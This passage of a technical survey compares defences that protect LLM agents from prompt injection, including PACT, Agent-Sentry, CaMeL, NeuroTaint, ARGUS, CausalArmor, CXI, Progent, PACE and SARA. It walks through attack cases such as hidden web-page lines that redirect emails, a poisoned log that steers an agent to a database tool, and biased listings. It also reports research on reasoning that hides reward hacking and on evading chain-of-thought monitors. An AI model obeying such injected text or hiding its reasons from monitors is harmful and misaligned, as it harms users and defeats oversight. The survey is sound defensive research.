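Fan and colleagues first supplied the correct roles and origins themselves. In 17 scenarios, PACT allowed all nine harmless calls and blocked all eight attacks. Their simplified version of CaMeL blocked every attack but also six of the harmless calls, and their version of FIDES blocked some harmless calls and allowed some attacks. PACT's perfect score follows almost directly from its rule when the labels are correct, so the test mainly shows that six roles are enough to describe these scenarios.

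On AgentDojo, PACT had to infer the roles and origins itself. The table gives results for the three models that Fan and colleagues describe as the strongest. CaMeL and PACT both stopped the attacks for all 27 attacker goals in the test.

| Model | Tasks completed without a defence | With CaMeL | With PACT | Goals resisted without a defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% | 26 of 27 |
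| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% | 26 of 27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% | 24 of 27 |

PACT completed 8 to 16 percentage points more tasks than CaMeL at the same level of security. The security result is based on few cases, since the undefended agents failed on only one to three goals. The gain in completed tasks is better supported because it was measured on all 97 user tasks. For two other models, Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus, the paper gives PACT's security as 96.3% in the text but 100% in the results table.

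PACT assigns roles mostly with rules based on argument names and descriptions, so an argument called "recipient" becomes a target. To find a value's origin, it looks for an exact match in the user's request or an earlier tool result, then tries rules for common transformations, and finally uses a language model. On 20 real MCP tools, it assigned the right role 87.1% of the time and the right origin 77.4% of the time.

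PACT's theorem guarantees that a value with the wrong tag for its role will not pass, but a deployed system has to infer the tags, and more than a fifth of the origins PACT inferred were wrong. Many of these errors don't harm security. For example, PACT might label Ana's address as external and block an email the user wanted. But if it labels the attacker's address as coming from the user, the email passes the check and is sent. When the origin is unclear, PACT chooses the less trusted label, which makes it block more legitimate actions and complete fewer tasks. Fan and colleagues found that the most serious remaining problem was giving tool results too much trust.

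The pattern of errors matters as much as the rate. When Fan and colleagues assigned half of all roles at random, PACT still stopped 88% of attacks with its additional safety policies on. It stopped only 40% when they labelled every target as content. If a tool's author gives the recipient argument a misleading name, PACT could mislabel that target as content on every call.

CaMeL and FIDES avoid much of this guesswork because the runtime passes a stored value directly into the call and tracks its origin. PACT has to reconstruct the origin after the model has read everything and written the argument itself. Exact matching works for an address copied from the page, but it cannot detect influence that leaves no copied text, such as a hidden line that causes the model to choose the wrong address when the user's request contains two.

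99% of label checks finish in under 272 microseconds. Setting up contracts for a week-long trial took 75 minutes. In the trial's 280 calls to 15 tools, PACT blocked all 13 attacks and none of the 267 legitimate calls. This suggests the labels can be accurate enough for a small, stable set of tools.

### Agent-Sentry: learning from earlier runs

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) uses provenance to check whether a call resembles an agent's earlier legitimate behaviour. It records each run as a graph whose nodes are the user's request and the tool calls, with an edge from each source of an argument to the call that uses that argument. In a normal run of the example, the edge for the recipient comes from the user's request and the edge for the body from the call that fetched the page.

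One measurement on the graph counts how many untrusted retrievals in a row lie behind a value. For an argument with sources *S*, the depth is

*D*(*S*) = the largest value of *d*(*c*) among the sources *c* in *S*,

where *d*(*c*) = 0 if *c* is not an untrusted retrieval. Otherwise, *d*(*c*) is 1 plus the greatest depth among the arguments of *c* itself. Ana's address from the user's request has depth 0. An address copied from a page has depth 1 if the user supplied the page's link. If that page contains a link to a second page and the agent copies an address from there, the depth is 2. Sequeira and colleagues treat a depth of two or more as a sign that someone has passed an injection through several sources. Ordinary browsing also involves following links, however, so depth is only one of 17 features that the system weighs.

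A classifier uses these features to allow a call, block it or mark it as ambiguous, without reading the retrieved text. For ambiguous calls, the system checks whether sensitive values, such as recipients and account numbers, appeared in earlier legitimate runs and whether they now come from a trusted source. A language model judges the remaining calls by comparing them with the user's request.

Checking both where an address came from and what the user asked for helps when the address is legitimate only in some tasks. In one AgentDojo environment, users sometimes ask the agent to email a contact named Lily White, and some attacks send mail to the same address. A fixed list of permitted addresses would either block the legitimate emails or allow the attacks. Agent-Sentry can block the email when the address came from an untrusted tool result and the user never asked to email anyone.

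Sequeira and colleagues built a test set of 5,380 runs, of which 3,299 were harmless and 2,081 were successful attacks. On runs it had not seen in training, Agent-Sentry allowed 96.4% of the harmless ones and blocked 96.8% of the attacks, and only 3.1% of its decisions needed the language model. They also tested it on the original tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, where the version trained only on the new test set allowed 64.4% of harmless runs and blocked 90.9% of attacks. AgentDyn is a later benchmark that *StepGuard* (2026) describes as having longer tasks, more replanning and helpful instructions from third parties.

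The paper's headline figures for those benchmarks are much better, at 95.1% and 94.3%, but they come from a version tested on the same runs used to build it. That version uses handwritten rules instead of the trained classifier, and it scored 87.1% and 93.2% with some runs held back. None of these figures is comparable with PACT's share of completed tasks, because they are the share of already successful runs that the system would have let through.

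Another weakness of the graph is that it relies on the model to report where each argument came from. An injection that changes the recipient might also cause the model to attribute the new address to the user. Agent-Sentry searches the text of untrusted results for the value, which exposes a false attribution if the address was copied exactly but can miss an address that the model has rewritten. Sequeira and colleagues also concede that a forged invoice may get through if it looks just like a real one.

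### Labels lost between agents

All these methods fail if a label disappears on the way to the tool. Suppose the agent in the example uses CaMeL and asks a sub-agent that also uses CaMeL to send the email. Its message contains the instruction "Email this summary to Ana" followed by the summary. The sub-agent treats the whole message as its user's request, so its privileged model reads the summary as trusted text. If the hidden line is still in the summary, the sub-agent may add a second email to its plan.

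Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents running on GPT-5.2. The user asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, but an instruction planted in the database led the last agent to also email the data to an outsider. The researchers also proved that protecting each agent separately cannot protect the whole team if the agents can freely pass on what their tools return.

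Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each handoff two channels. The sending agent passes the instruction as text that the receiving agent's privileged model can read, and the summary as a variable that the model can't read. Variables keep their labels when they move between agents, and the sending agent's interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool result. On the team version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time when each agent ran CaMeL separately and never with multi-CaMeL. On the maintenance benchmark, the second channel lowered the task completion rate by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

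### Attacks that leave the arguments clean

Suppose the agent also has a tool that empties the user's mailbox and takes one argument, which must be "true". The hidden line is an instruction to call it. The value "true" is a constant that does not come from the page, so it passes a check on arguments. Fan and colleagues exclude such attacks, in which the model chooses a dangerous tool but fills its arguments with trusted constants. CaMeL would block this one because the call is not in the plan, and FIDES can block it by requiring a trusted decision to call the tool. PACT could add the same requirement only by giving up its main advantage, since every decision is untrusted once the model has read the page.

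The page can also do harm through an argument it is allowed to control. If the hidden line makes the model add a link to a fake login page, the email still goes to Ana and its body still counts as content, so PACT lets it through. CaMeL and FIDES don't prevent this either, because the quarantined model reads the same line when it writes the summary. Costa and colleagues point out that a stricter policy could require the body to be trusted as well, but then the agent could never send a summary of a web page. On Agent-SafetyBench, a broader set of dangerous tasks, PACT blocked 90.1% of cases threatening property but only 48.1% of those involving misinformation.

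## Tracing what led the model to make the call

Taint tracking marks data that enters a program from outside and follows it through the program. It cannot follow the data through a language model, because the model can act on a text without copying any of it.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples. In the first, an agent rewrites a confidential note in its own words, so the resulting memo doesn't match any string in the source. In the second, an agent stores a financial forecast in memory and uses it in a report three days later, in a session whose log doesn't include the original document. In the third, a poisoned search result changes which tool the agent calls next.

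### Where the text came from and what it influenced

Suppose an agent is investigating why a software test failed and reads the test log, which outsiders can write to. Someone has planted a claim in the log that the fix requires a change to the production database, and the agent calls the database administration tool. A record of where each piece of text originated would mark the tool's name as trusted, because the name comes from the runtime's trusted list, even though the agent chose that tool because of the log.

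In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) uses a similar example to argue that a runtime should track influence as well as origin. The paper's system, CXI, keeps a set of possible influences for each sensitive argument and another for the decision to make the call. If the record is missing or ambiguous, CXI rejects the call.

The safest way to fill these sets is to include everything the model has read, as strict label rules do. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) takes this approach on the grounds that no general procedure can decide whether a text materially influenced a model's later decisions. The resulting record includes every text that could have influenced a call, but it does little to show which ones did. If the agent has read fifty pages, every later call has at least fifty possible influences.

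### NeuroTaint: reconstructing paths after a run

NeuroTaint, which Cai and colleagues published in April 2026, tries to narrow that list after a run ends. It takes the full log of prompts, written reasoning, tool calls and memory operations, plus a file that lists which tools bring in outside content (sources) and which have real effects (sinks). From these it builds a graph of how content moved through the run. When the agent saves content to memory, NeuroTaint stores the source labels with it and restores them when the agent retrieves that content, even in a later session.

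For each call to a sink, it compares the arguments with every source that has a path to the call:

1. It looks for a unique code that it attached to the source text when the agent read it.
2. It finds the longest sequence that appears in the same order in both texts. A sequence at least 15% as long as the shorter text counts as a match.
3. It converts both texts to vectors that represent their meaning and accepts a cosine similarity of 0.60 or more.
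4. It repeats the vector comparison on short passages of the source, so that one planted paragraph does not disappear in a long page.

If none of these finds a match, NeuroTaint checks whether the source influenced the call without being copied into it. It replaces the source with a neutral placeholder, such as "No relevant information found", and a second model judges whether the agent would still have made the call. That judgment is only a prediction, and the confidence score is the second model's own estimate.

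Cai and colleagues wrote 400 test scenarios for 20 agent frameworks, half of them with a flow from a source to a sink. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows, including 37 of the 40 that required the counterfactual step, and raised 16 false alarms. Most of the misses involved text that the agent had paraphrased several times. The audit added 0.25 seconds per unit of execution, and each query to the judge used 457 tokens on average.

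When used as a detector, FIDES found 108 flows and raised 106 false alarms. The comparison is somewhat unfair because FIDES is designed to block calls, not to explain them.

The scenario labels are based on what the designers intended, not on a measured effect on the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran the scenarios, NeuroTaint's detection rate fell to 54.7%. Cai and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the stronger model resisting some attacks, so that the labelled flow never happened.

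### ARGUS: checking the evidence for an action

NeuroTaint can identify the source of a bad email only after the agent has sent it. ARGUS (Weng, Feng et al., 2026) builds a similar graph during the run and checks each action that would change something before the agent executes it. It is meant for requests that leave details open, such as "pay my latest electricity bill". The agent has to take the amount and the account from the bill, but an attacker might also have planted a line there demanding a "service charge" payable to someone else.

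The graph has an edge from everything in the model's input to the action the model produced, and from the action to its result. These edges record what the model was exposed to. Four further steps, which rely on language models, then look for the evidence behind the action:

1. ARGUS divides each new text into passages and labels them benign or anomalous. A claim that a payment is due "per compliance policy" is anomalous if the agent has never retrieved such a policy.
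2. When the agent proposes an action, ARGUS traces each argument back to the passages that support it.
3. If any of those passages is anomalous, ARGUS checks whether the benign passages alone would justify the same argument.
4. It compares the whole action with limits that it derived from the user's request at the start.

Weng and colleagues tested ARGUS on AgentLure, their own benchmark of 320 attacks tailored to the surrounding task. Removing the first step raised the share of successful attacks from 3.8% to 25.0%. When attackers knew the full design and could see why ARGUS had blocked their earlier attempts, they succeeded 5.9% of the time overall and 15.0% of the time when they used misleading messages passed between agents.

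An ARGUS record shows whether good evidence supports an action, but that evidence may not be what caused the action. Wang and colleagues note that a false item in memory can cause an action without supporting it. Conversely, a genuine bill may support a payment of $80 even if the model took the figure from a line an attacker planted. ARGUS would rightly allow that payment, but an investigator who read its record as a causal explanation would miss the attack.

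### Removing or weakening a source

Counterfactual attribution measures influence more directly, by changing the model's input and observing whether its behaviour changes. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, remove one part of the context at a time. For a proposed call *Y*, a context *C* and a part *X* of that context, the influence of *X* is

Δ(*X*) = log *P*(*Y* | *C*) − log *P*(*Y* | *C* without *X*),

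divided by the length of *Y* in tokens. In the email example, a model that hasn't seen the web page would almost never produce the attacker's address, so the page's influence on the injected call is large. Removing the user's request changes the probability much less.

CausalArmor flags a source *S* if Δ(*S*) > Δ(*U*) − τ, where *U* is the user's request and τ sets how cautious the system is. At τ = 0, it flags any source with more influence than the user's request. A language model then removes instructions from the flagged text, and the agent regenerates its next action.

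Many commercial services don't reveal the probabilities this requires. Kim and colleagues therefore calculate them with a smaller open model, Gemma 3 12B, assuming that both models depend on the context in similar ways. They acknowledge that an attacker could tune an injection against the smaller model, or spread it over several sources so that no single source stands out.

Removing a page also removes facts that the task may need. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the facts but makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the text. It uses a language model to rewrite structured data as prose and instructions as reported statements, so "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent." A stronger setting also plays down any reasons the text gives for acting.

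AttriGuard then reruns the agent's current step with the rewritten text and the original history of actions. If the second run calls the same function with the same arguments, the call goes ahead. If only the arguments differ, another model judges whether the call still fits the user's task. If the second run doesn't call the function, AttriGuard blocks the call.

The table shows results from each system's own evaluation. The tests and models differ, so the rows do not rank the systems.

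| System and test | Successful attacks without and with it | Tasks completed without and with it, no attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalArmor, DoomArena with Gemini 3 Pro | 88.9%, 3.7% | 73.6%, 71.0% | 1.38 times the running time |
| AttriGuard, AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9%, 0% | 57.6%, 67.4% | 32.4 seconds per task under attack, up from 11.5 |
| ARGUS, AgentLure with GPT-4o-mini | 28.8%, 3.8% | 92.5%, 87.5% | 1.24 times the tokens |

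AttriGuard's gain in completed tasks did not carry over to Llama 3.3, where completion fell from 59.8% to 54.4%. He and colleagues also let an automated attacker make up to 200 attempts on each of 61 cases. It succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama. All the successful attacks got the agent to visit a particular website, an action it could plausibly treat as part of the user's task.

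### When legitimate influence looks like an attack

A user may ask an agent to pay Alice and let it look up her account number. The banking tool's answer then strongly influences the payment, as it should. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, tested whether influence scores can distinguish this legitimate influence from an attack. They built 24 matched cases in which the same authorised action took a required value either from the user or from a legitimate tool. They reconstructed CausalArmor's score from its published description because the code was unavailable.

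Moving the value to the tool made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases with both scoring models. With Llama, this moved the score by 1.18 on average, while replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one, such as paying someone else, moved it by only 0.53. A threshold that flagged no authorised actions caught 12 of 48 unauthorised ones with Llama and 18 of 48 with Gemma.

The score measured influence correctly, since it followed the value to its new source. But it can't show whether the user gave permission, because an authorised lookup and an injected instruction can both strongly influence the call.

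On the matched cases, AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorised calls and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. It skipped further review of calls that exactly matched the second run, which were 57.5% of the unauthorised calls and 29.2% of the authorised ones.

AttriGuard did better in complete runs of 14 more natural tasks. When outside text conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 2 of 70 runs with AttriGuard and 17 of 70 without it. The agent went on to do what the user wanted in 12 of the 13 cases where AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised call, but in none of the nine where it wrongly blocked an authorised one.

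Ahad and colleagues also found that 18 of 168 sensitive calls ran without the usual check, because an earlier block had left the software in the wrong state. A log should therefore record which checks ran on each call, since the entry "AttriGuard enabled" would have been true of all 168 calls, including the 18 that skipped the check.

### Signals from inside the model

The tests so far use only the model's inputs and outputs, but someone with access to its weights can also examine its internal activations. TaskTracker (Abdelnabi et al., 2025) records these activations after the model reads the user's instruction and again after it reads the outside text. A linear classifier trained on clean and injected examples then uses the difference to detect whether the text has given the model a new task.

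The classifier separated clean texts from injected ones almost perfectly, including kinds of attack absent from its training data. It also takes little compute, because it needs only an extra pass over the input and no generated text. However, it detects a shift in the model's task without identifying which later call or argument the text affected. He and colleagues point out that such methods require access to internal states, which many deployed agents don't have. For a hosted model, the provider would have to run the check and the owner would have to trust the result.

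### Whether written reasoning gives the real causes

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they act, and many logs store this text next to the call as if it explained the call. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this assumption in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer after the hint was added, the hint had evidently influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint.

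"Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" tested how often models' written reasoning mentions a hint in the prompt when that hint changes their answer to a multiple-choice question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In a separate experiment, models learned to exploit flaws in how a training environment awarded points. They exploited the flaws on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of six environments their reasoning mentioned the flaw less than 2% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 are now old, and answering a multiple-choice question is simpler than choosing a tool call, but the experiments show that fluent and relevant reasoning can omit the cause of a decision.

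Reasoning seems more informative when the model needs it to do the task. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models struggled to hide harmful intentions from a monitor when the harmful task was hard enough to require written steps. The models could learn to evade the monitor, but only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people. A model can redirect an email to an address it copied from a web page without writing any such steps, so reasoning that doesn't mention the page is especially weak evidence that the page didn't influence the call.

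Once an injection has entered the model's written reasoning, that reasoning may itself cause the model to repeat the malicious call, even after the runtime has cleaned the original text. Kim and colleagues' CausalArmor therefore hides the earlier reasoning as well. Without this step, the average attack success rate rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

A log should therefore label this text as the model's stated reasoning and keep it separate from the record of sources. An investigator has a strong lead if the hidden line on the web page appears in the reasoning, but still has to check where the address came from if the reasoning contains only the claim that it belongs to Ana. Questioning the agent afterwards is no substitute for this check because, as He and colleagues warn, a compromised model can invent a justification for what it did.

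### Judgment integrity

An attacker can sometimes steer an agent without adding a tool call or changing an address. In the earlier example, a user lets an agent choose running shoes under $120. One seller adds to its listing that "leading experts regard this as the finest shoe ever made," and this boast leads the agent to buy that pair for $119. The call still passes every provenance check because the shop is genuine, the user authorised a purchase, the price is within the limit and the product number comes from the shop's catalogue.

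A counterfactual test that removes the whole listing is no help, because an honest choice of those shoes would also disappear without it. The test has to remove only the text that should not matter, since judgment integrity, as Qu and colleagues define it, requires the decision *J*(*q*, *d*) on a request *q* and data *d* to stay the same when someone adds an irrelevant insertion δ to the data. A model may answer differently each time, so a practical test has to compare probabilities over many runs. For every possible decision *a*, it should find that

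Pr[*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ δ) = *a*] = Pr[*J*(*q*, *d*) = *a*].

If the agent picks the shoes in 30% of runs without the boast and 80% with it, the boast has influenced the decision. Such tests can reveal a violation but can't rule one out, because nobody can try every possible insertion. They are also hard to use during a live purchase, because the runtime has only the listing as the seller wrote it and would first have to work out which sentences are irrelevant. That can depend on the facts as much as on the wording. If experts really do prefer the shoe, their opinion is a good reason to buy it.

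Real agents respond to such features. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah and colleagues placed shopping agents in a simulated marketplace and randomly varied the listings. A product's position on the page affected the agents' choices, and small changes to a description could substantially raise a seller's market share. Lin (2025) examined 18 manuscripts that contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers, some of which demanded a positive review. If a reviewing agent obeyed, it would still use the right tool and submit its review to the right journal for the right paper.

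Qu and colleagues say that filters that remove injected instructions partly protect against biased reviews. A filter could catch a hidden demand for praise, but it might miss open self-promotion, which looks like ordinary marketing. AttriGuard explicitly excludes biased reviews from its scope because it examines tool calls, not the quality of the text they carry.

### Causal evidence or deterministic checks

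There are good reasons not to let causal evidence decide whether a call may run. A deterministic rule gives the same answer each time, regardless of how a web page is worded. Ahad and colleagues' results also show that a system can measure influence correctly and still block the wrong calls.

Designers can sometimes prevent an influence instead of measuring it. In CXI, an open-weight model generates each sensitive argument from a separate context that contains no raw untrusted text. With a hosted model, the runtime can do something similar by sending a separate request that contains only approved inputs. The planted log line then can't lead the model to choose the database tool. Trusted code may still extract a specific value from the log, such as the path of the file that failed, and release it for one argument only. This works when the developer knows in advance which values the task will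 need.

NeuroTaint also raised false alarms in 16 of 200 scenarios with no flow, or 8%. At that rate, an audit of 10,000 calls that included ten harmful ones would flag about 800 harmless calls along with nine or ten harmful ones. The rate in ordinary use may be lower, since some of the test scenarios were deliberately difficult, but reviewers would still spend most of their time on harmless calls.

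Deterministic checks, however, can't show which of fifty pages changed the agent's decision, and they can't detect a biased purchase. Imperfect evidence is much more useful after an incident, when the investigator already knows that the call was harmful and needs to find its source. During a run, the runtime can safely use such evidence to add caution, for example by asking the user to confirm a suspicious call, as He and colleagues suggest, but the evidence should never override a rule that would block the call.

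An investigator can also test a suspected cause by repeating the step many times with and without the suspicious text. If the model writes to the attacker in 19 of 20 runs with the hidden line and in none of the runs without it, the line is very probably the cause. The test requires the exact context, model version and sampling settings, so it is impossible if the log keeps only the model's stated reasons.

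## Authorising the exact action before it runs

The best place for the gate is immediately before a call executes. Li and colleagues point out that the runtime then has the concrete arguments, the user's authenticated request, a record of what the agent has read and the power to stop the call, none of which someone vetting a tool in advance has. The gate also needs a standard for allowing or blocking calls, and the simplest is a written list of rules.

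### Rules for tool names and arguments

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules, each with a trigger, a check and an action to enforce. Suppose a user who regularly sends money to a son called Bob asks an agent to transfer $100 to him. A rule triggered by any bank transfer checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. This would catch a payment to a colleague called Bob, provided the code behind the check can tell the two Bobs apart. Such rules prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and added only milliseconds. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules for household robots, they caught only 71% of hazards.

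An AgentSpec rule restricts only the events its author thought of. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is stricter and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In one example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the agent needs permission to read mail and to post. But one of the emails it then reads contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider, which would also require a new permission.

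Progent therefore controls how the policy can grow. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a change from *P* to *P*′ takes effect automatically only when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

A solver, a program that decides logical formulas, checks this condition. Any added permission waits for an approver, which can be a person or a fixed setting such as "deny all". Even if an injection manipulates the model that writes the policy, it can't expand the agent's permissions without approval.

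Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and only 6% of policy updates needed approval. Its results were much weaker when Li and colleagues tested it on the PASB benchmark, where between 62.5% and 80% of attacks in the worst category still succeeded, depending on the model.

A rule over tool names and arguments may fix the recipient of a message but accept any text as its body. Such rules also usually don't cover whether a web page led the agent to make the call, whether the call may run twice, or what a script passed as an argument will do.

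### The six steps of CXI

CXI, the system by Santos-Grueiro that tracks influence as well as origin, requires separate authority for a call's arguments, for its effect and for the decision to make it at all. Suppose a coding agent reads the log of a failed software build, which outsiders can partly write, and proposes to edit the file that the log names. The gate handles the proposal in six steps:

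1. **Write the manifest.** The gate converts the call into one canonical form, for example by resolving the file path against the current repository. The resulting action manifest also records whose authority the call uses, the version of the policy, the state of the repository and a single-use number.
2. **Check the fields.** For the tool's name and every other protected field, the gate examines everything that may have influenced the value. Each influence must be either trusted or a typed release, which is a value that trusted code has taken from untrusted text, validated and approved for one field only.
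3. **Check the exact effect.** A patch, a database query or a shell command can change far more than its wording suggests. Trusted code for that type of action works out what the call would actually change, and a validator must authorise that change.
4. **Authorise the event.** The gate looks for a capability that allows this call to happen now. The capability sets limits on the operation, the number of retries, the order of calls and the time.
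5. **Issue a lease.** A ledger marks the capability as spent and returns a lease, a single-use permission to execute this manifest.
6. **Execute.** The tool runs only when the gate presents the lease.

For a manifest *m*, the rule is

Admit(*m*) ⇒ Fields(*m*) ∧ Effects(*m*) ∧ Invoke(*m*).

The same log can therefore be acceptable in one field and unacceptable in another.

| Text in the build log | Where the agent tries to use it | Decision |
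|---|---|---|
| Path of the file that failed | File-path argument | Admitted after validation |
| The same path | Target of a new build | Rejected |
| The line with the error | Quotation in a comment | Admitted as plain text |
| "Fix this with the database tool" | Name of the tool | Rejected |
| "Change approved" | Approval status | Rejected |
| "Retry until it works" | Number of retries | Rejected |

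An attacker who controls the log can still point the agent to the wrong file if the policy allows edits to that file. The quoted line also stays untrusted, so if another bot later reads the comment and acts on it, that bot's gate has to treat the line as outside text again.

### Binding every approval to one manifest

If approvals are separate, an attacker might combine a valid file path from one action with a valid permission from another. CXI prevents this by requiring the evidence for the fields, the authorisation of the effect and the capability to refer to the same manifest. If anyone changes the path after the field check, the manifest's hash changes and the ledger does not issue a lease.

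The binding also covers the circumstances of the action. Suppose a validator approves a patch against Monday's version of a repository, and someone then adds a security check. On Tuesday's version, the same patch might remove that check. The manifest includes the version the validator examined, so the approval doesn't work on Tuesday's version.

Leases guard against repeated actions. If two copies of an agent present the same capability at once, the ledger gives a lease to only one of them. In ten fault tests with 29 attempts to spend a capability, the ledger rejected 19, recognised two as repeats of an earlier request and never admitted an action twice. This doesn't guarantee that an email goes out exactly once, because a mail server might send the message and crash before confirming it. A retry would then send a second copy unless the server recognised the repeat.

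### CXI's results and what it takes on trust

Santos-Grueiro ran 720 AgentDojo episodes with 1,739 model calls. In the conditions that used the full gate, the gate issued 204 leases, and no call ran with an unauthorised field, effect or event. Agents safely completed 199 of the 720 episodes, but this isn't a completion rate for CXI because the episodes cover six test conditions.

A second test consisted of 400 episodes of work on code repositories. The agents safely completed 231 (58%), again with no observed escapes. Of the remaining 169 episodes, 73 failed because the software couldn't parse the model's output, and 61 because no validator had authorised the proposed effect. In the other 35, the authorised action ran but didn't solve the task, which shows that an authorised change can still be a bad one. An agent without a gate would also fail some of these tasks, but the 61 refusals are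 the clearest sign of how the gate limits task completion.

In one adversarial test, models proposed unauthorised values in 196 of 300 cases, and a prompt that explained the policy reduced this only to 67. Santos-Grueiro compared CXI with partial designs on 20 attack cases. A simplified check on each argument's role and origin stopped 12, but missed attacks on whether a call should happen at all and attacks that substituted evidence from another action. CXI stopped all 20, but the cases target the types of authority that it was built to check.

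All of this depends on the runtime, the tools, the stored approvals, the code that tracks influence, the validators and the policy being trustworthy and correct. It also depends on complete mediation, meaning that every action must pass through the gate. A helper function that writes files directly would bypass it. Writing the policy takes considerable work. The 24 types of action in the evaluation had 149 fields, of which 85 needed protection. The gate also enforces any mistakes in the policy, and an audit of the policies initially produced 18 findings, including payloads with effects that the policy did not cover and approvals written as ordinary prose.

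### PACE: cutting paths and checking effects

PACE, from Li and colleagues, runs two checks at the gate. The path check builds a graph of how data reached the pending call and looks for routes from untrusted or secret data to an unsafe effect. It then computes a minimum cut, the cheapest set of links whose removal would block every such route. The cost of cutting a link *e* is

κ(*e*) = the cost of the cheapest suitable intervention, if *e* belongs to the pending call and one exists; ∞ otherwise.

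Earlier calls have infinite weight because the runtime cannot undo them, so the cut must fall on the pending call. This usually means blocking the call, since removing one argument rarely guarantees that the data can't get through another way.

The effect check compares what the call would do with permissions compiled from the user's authenticated request. It has nine conditions, including that a permission covers the action, the arguments match that permission, the action stays within budget and keeps secrets confidential, and the request is still current.

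The two checks can disagree. Suppose the rules class outgoing email as an unsafe effect. In the email to Ana Ruiz, a path runs from the web page through the summary to the message, so the path check blocks the call. The effect check accepts it because the user asked for exactly this email. If the recipient is the attacker, the effect check also rejects the call.

Li and colleagues describe two versions of PACE that handle this disagreement differently. PACE-C keeps the block, and their proof that no represented unsafe path survives applies to this version. PACE-P restores a blocked call when the effect check accepts it, and can also apply approved repairs without checking the result again. Every experiment used PACE-P, which has a weaker guarantee. An irreversible or outward action beyond the user's authority can run only through one of those repairs, provided that PACE-P's permissions and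 descriptions of effects are correct.

Li and colleagues tested PACE-P on eight benchmarks with three models. It had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in another 14. The completion rate for legitimate tasks fell by at most 2.9 percentage points on the full benchmarks. Protection was uneven, and 30.8% of attacks against gpt-5.6-luna still succeeded in one InjecAgent test. In a smaller test of 30 AgentDojo cases, an automated attacker that adapted to the defence succeeded in 21 without PACE and in none with it. With so few cases, the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as about 11%.

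A further experiment on 1,167 cases separated the contributions of the two checks:

| Configuration | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDyn tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 37.4% | 76.8% | 66.7% |
| Path check only | 0% | 13.6% | 0% |
| Effect check only | 0% | 64.6% | 36.7% |
| Full PACE-P | 0% | 67.2% | 33.3% |

The path check proposed blocking 5,842 of 6,647 calls on AgentDyn, and the agent completed tasks only because the effect check restored many of them. PACE-C would have kept those blocks, so it would probably complete few tasks. The effect check also accounts for most of the measured security, and the full system showed no security benefit over a simpler combination. The published results therefore mainly support checking a call against the user's request, and provide little evidence about the version with the stronger proof.

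### Actions that outside text suggested

The path check blocks too much because legitimate tasks also depend on outside text. For example, a user may ask an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent can learn the file's identifier only from a search result, and the same result may contain a line asking the agent to send a copy to someone else.

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), published in August, presents a system called SARA that keeps the two apart with three records:

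- A contract derived from the user's request, which sets the limits of the agent's authority.
- A list of actions and arguments that outside text has suggested, which SARA keeps until the task ends.
- A history of calls that it allowed and that succeeded, which can supply details such as the file's identifier.

Once outside text has suggested an action, SARA allows a call with a real effect only if the action falls within the contract, follows from successful earlier steps, and has acceptable support for every argument. Suppose an injected line suggests an attacker's address, and the agent then looks that address up in a directory. The address now appears in the history of successful calls, but SARA doesn't count this as support because the address first arrived as part of a suggested action. Without this rule, the attack success rate on AgentDojo rose from 0.06% to 0.65%.

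With SARA, attacks succeeded at most 0.63% of the time across two benchmarks and two models, compared with 15.8% to 33.3% without a defence. SARA lowered completion of ordinary tasks by 6 to 12 percentage points, while CaMeL lowered it by 16 to 40 points in the same tests. SARA used about twice as many input tokens as an undefended agent.

SARA's gate is less predictable than CXI's because language models write the contract, look for suggested actions and evaluate the calls. If the model that reads a web page fails to detect an injected instruction, full review may never start. SARA therefore offers no formal guarantee. Its low attack rates were measured against the benchmarks' fixed wordings, not against an attacker who had studied SARA.

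### What a person sees before approving

Many systems ask a person to decide whether an action should run. In CXI terms, the person's approval becomes trusted evidence for that action, whereas the word "approved" in a build log does not. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue that such an approval offers protection only if a compromised agent cannot produce it and it covers exactly the action that runs.

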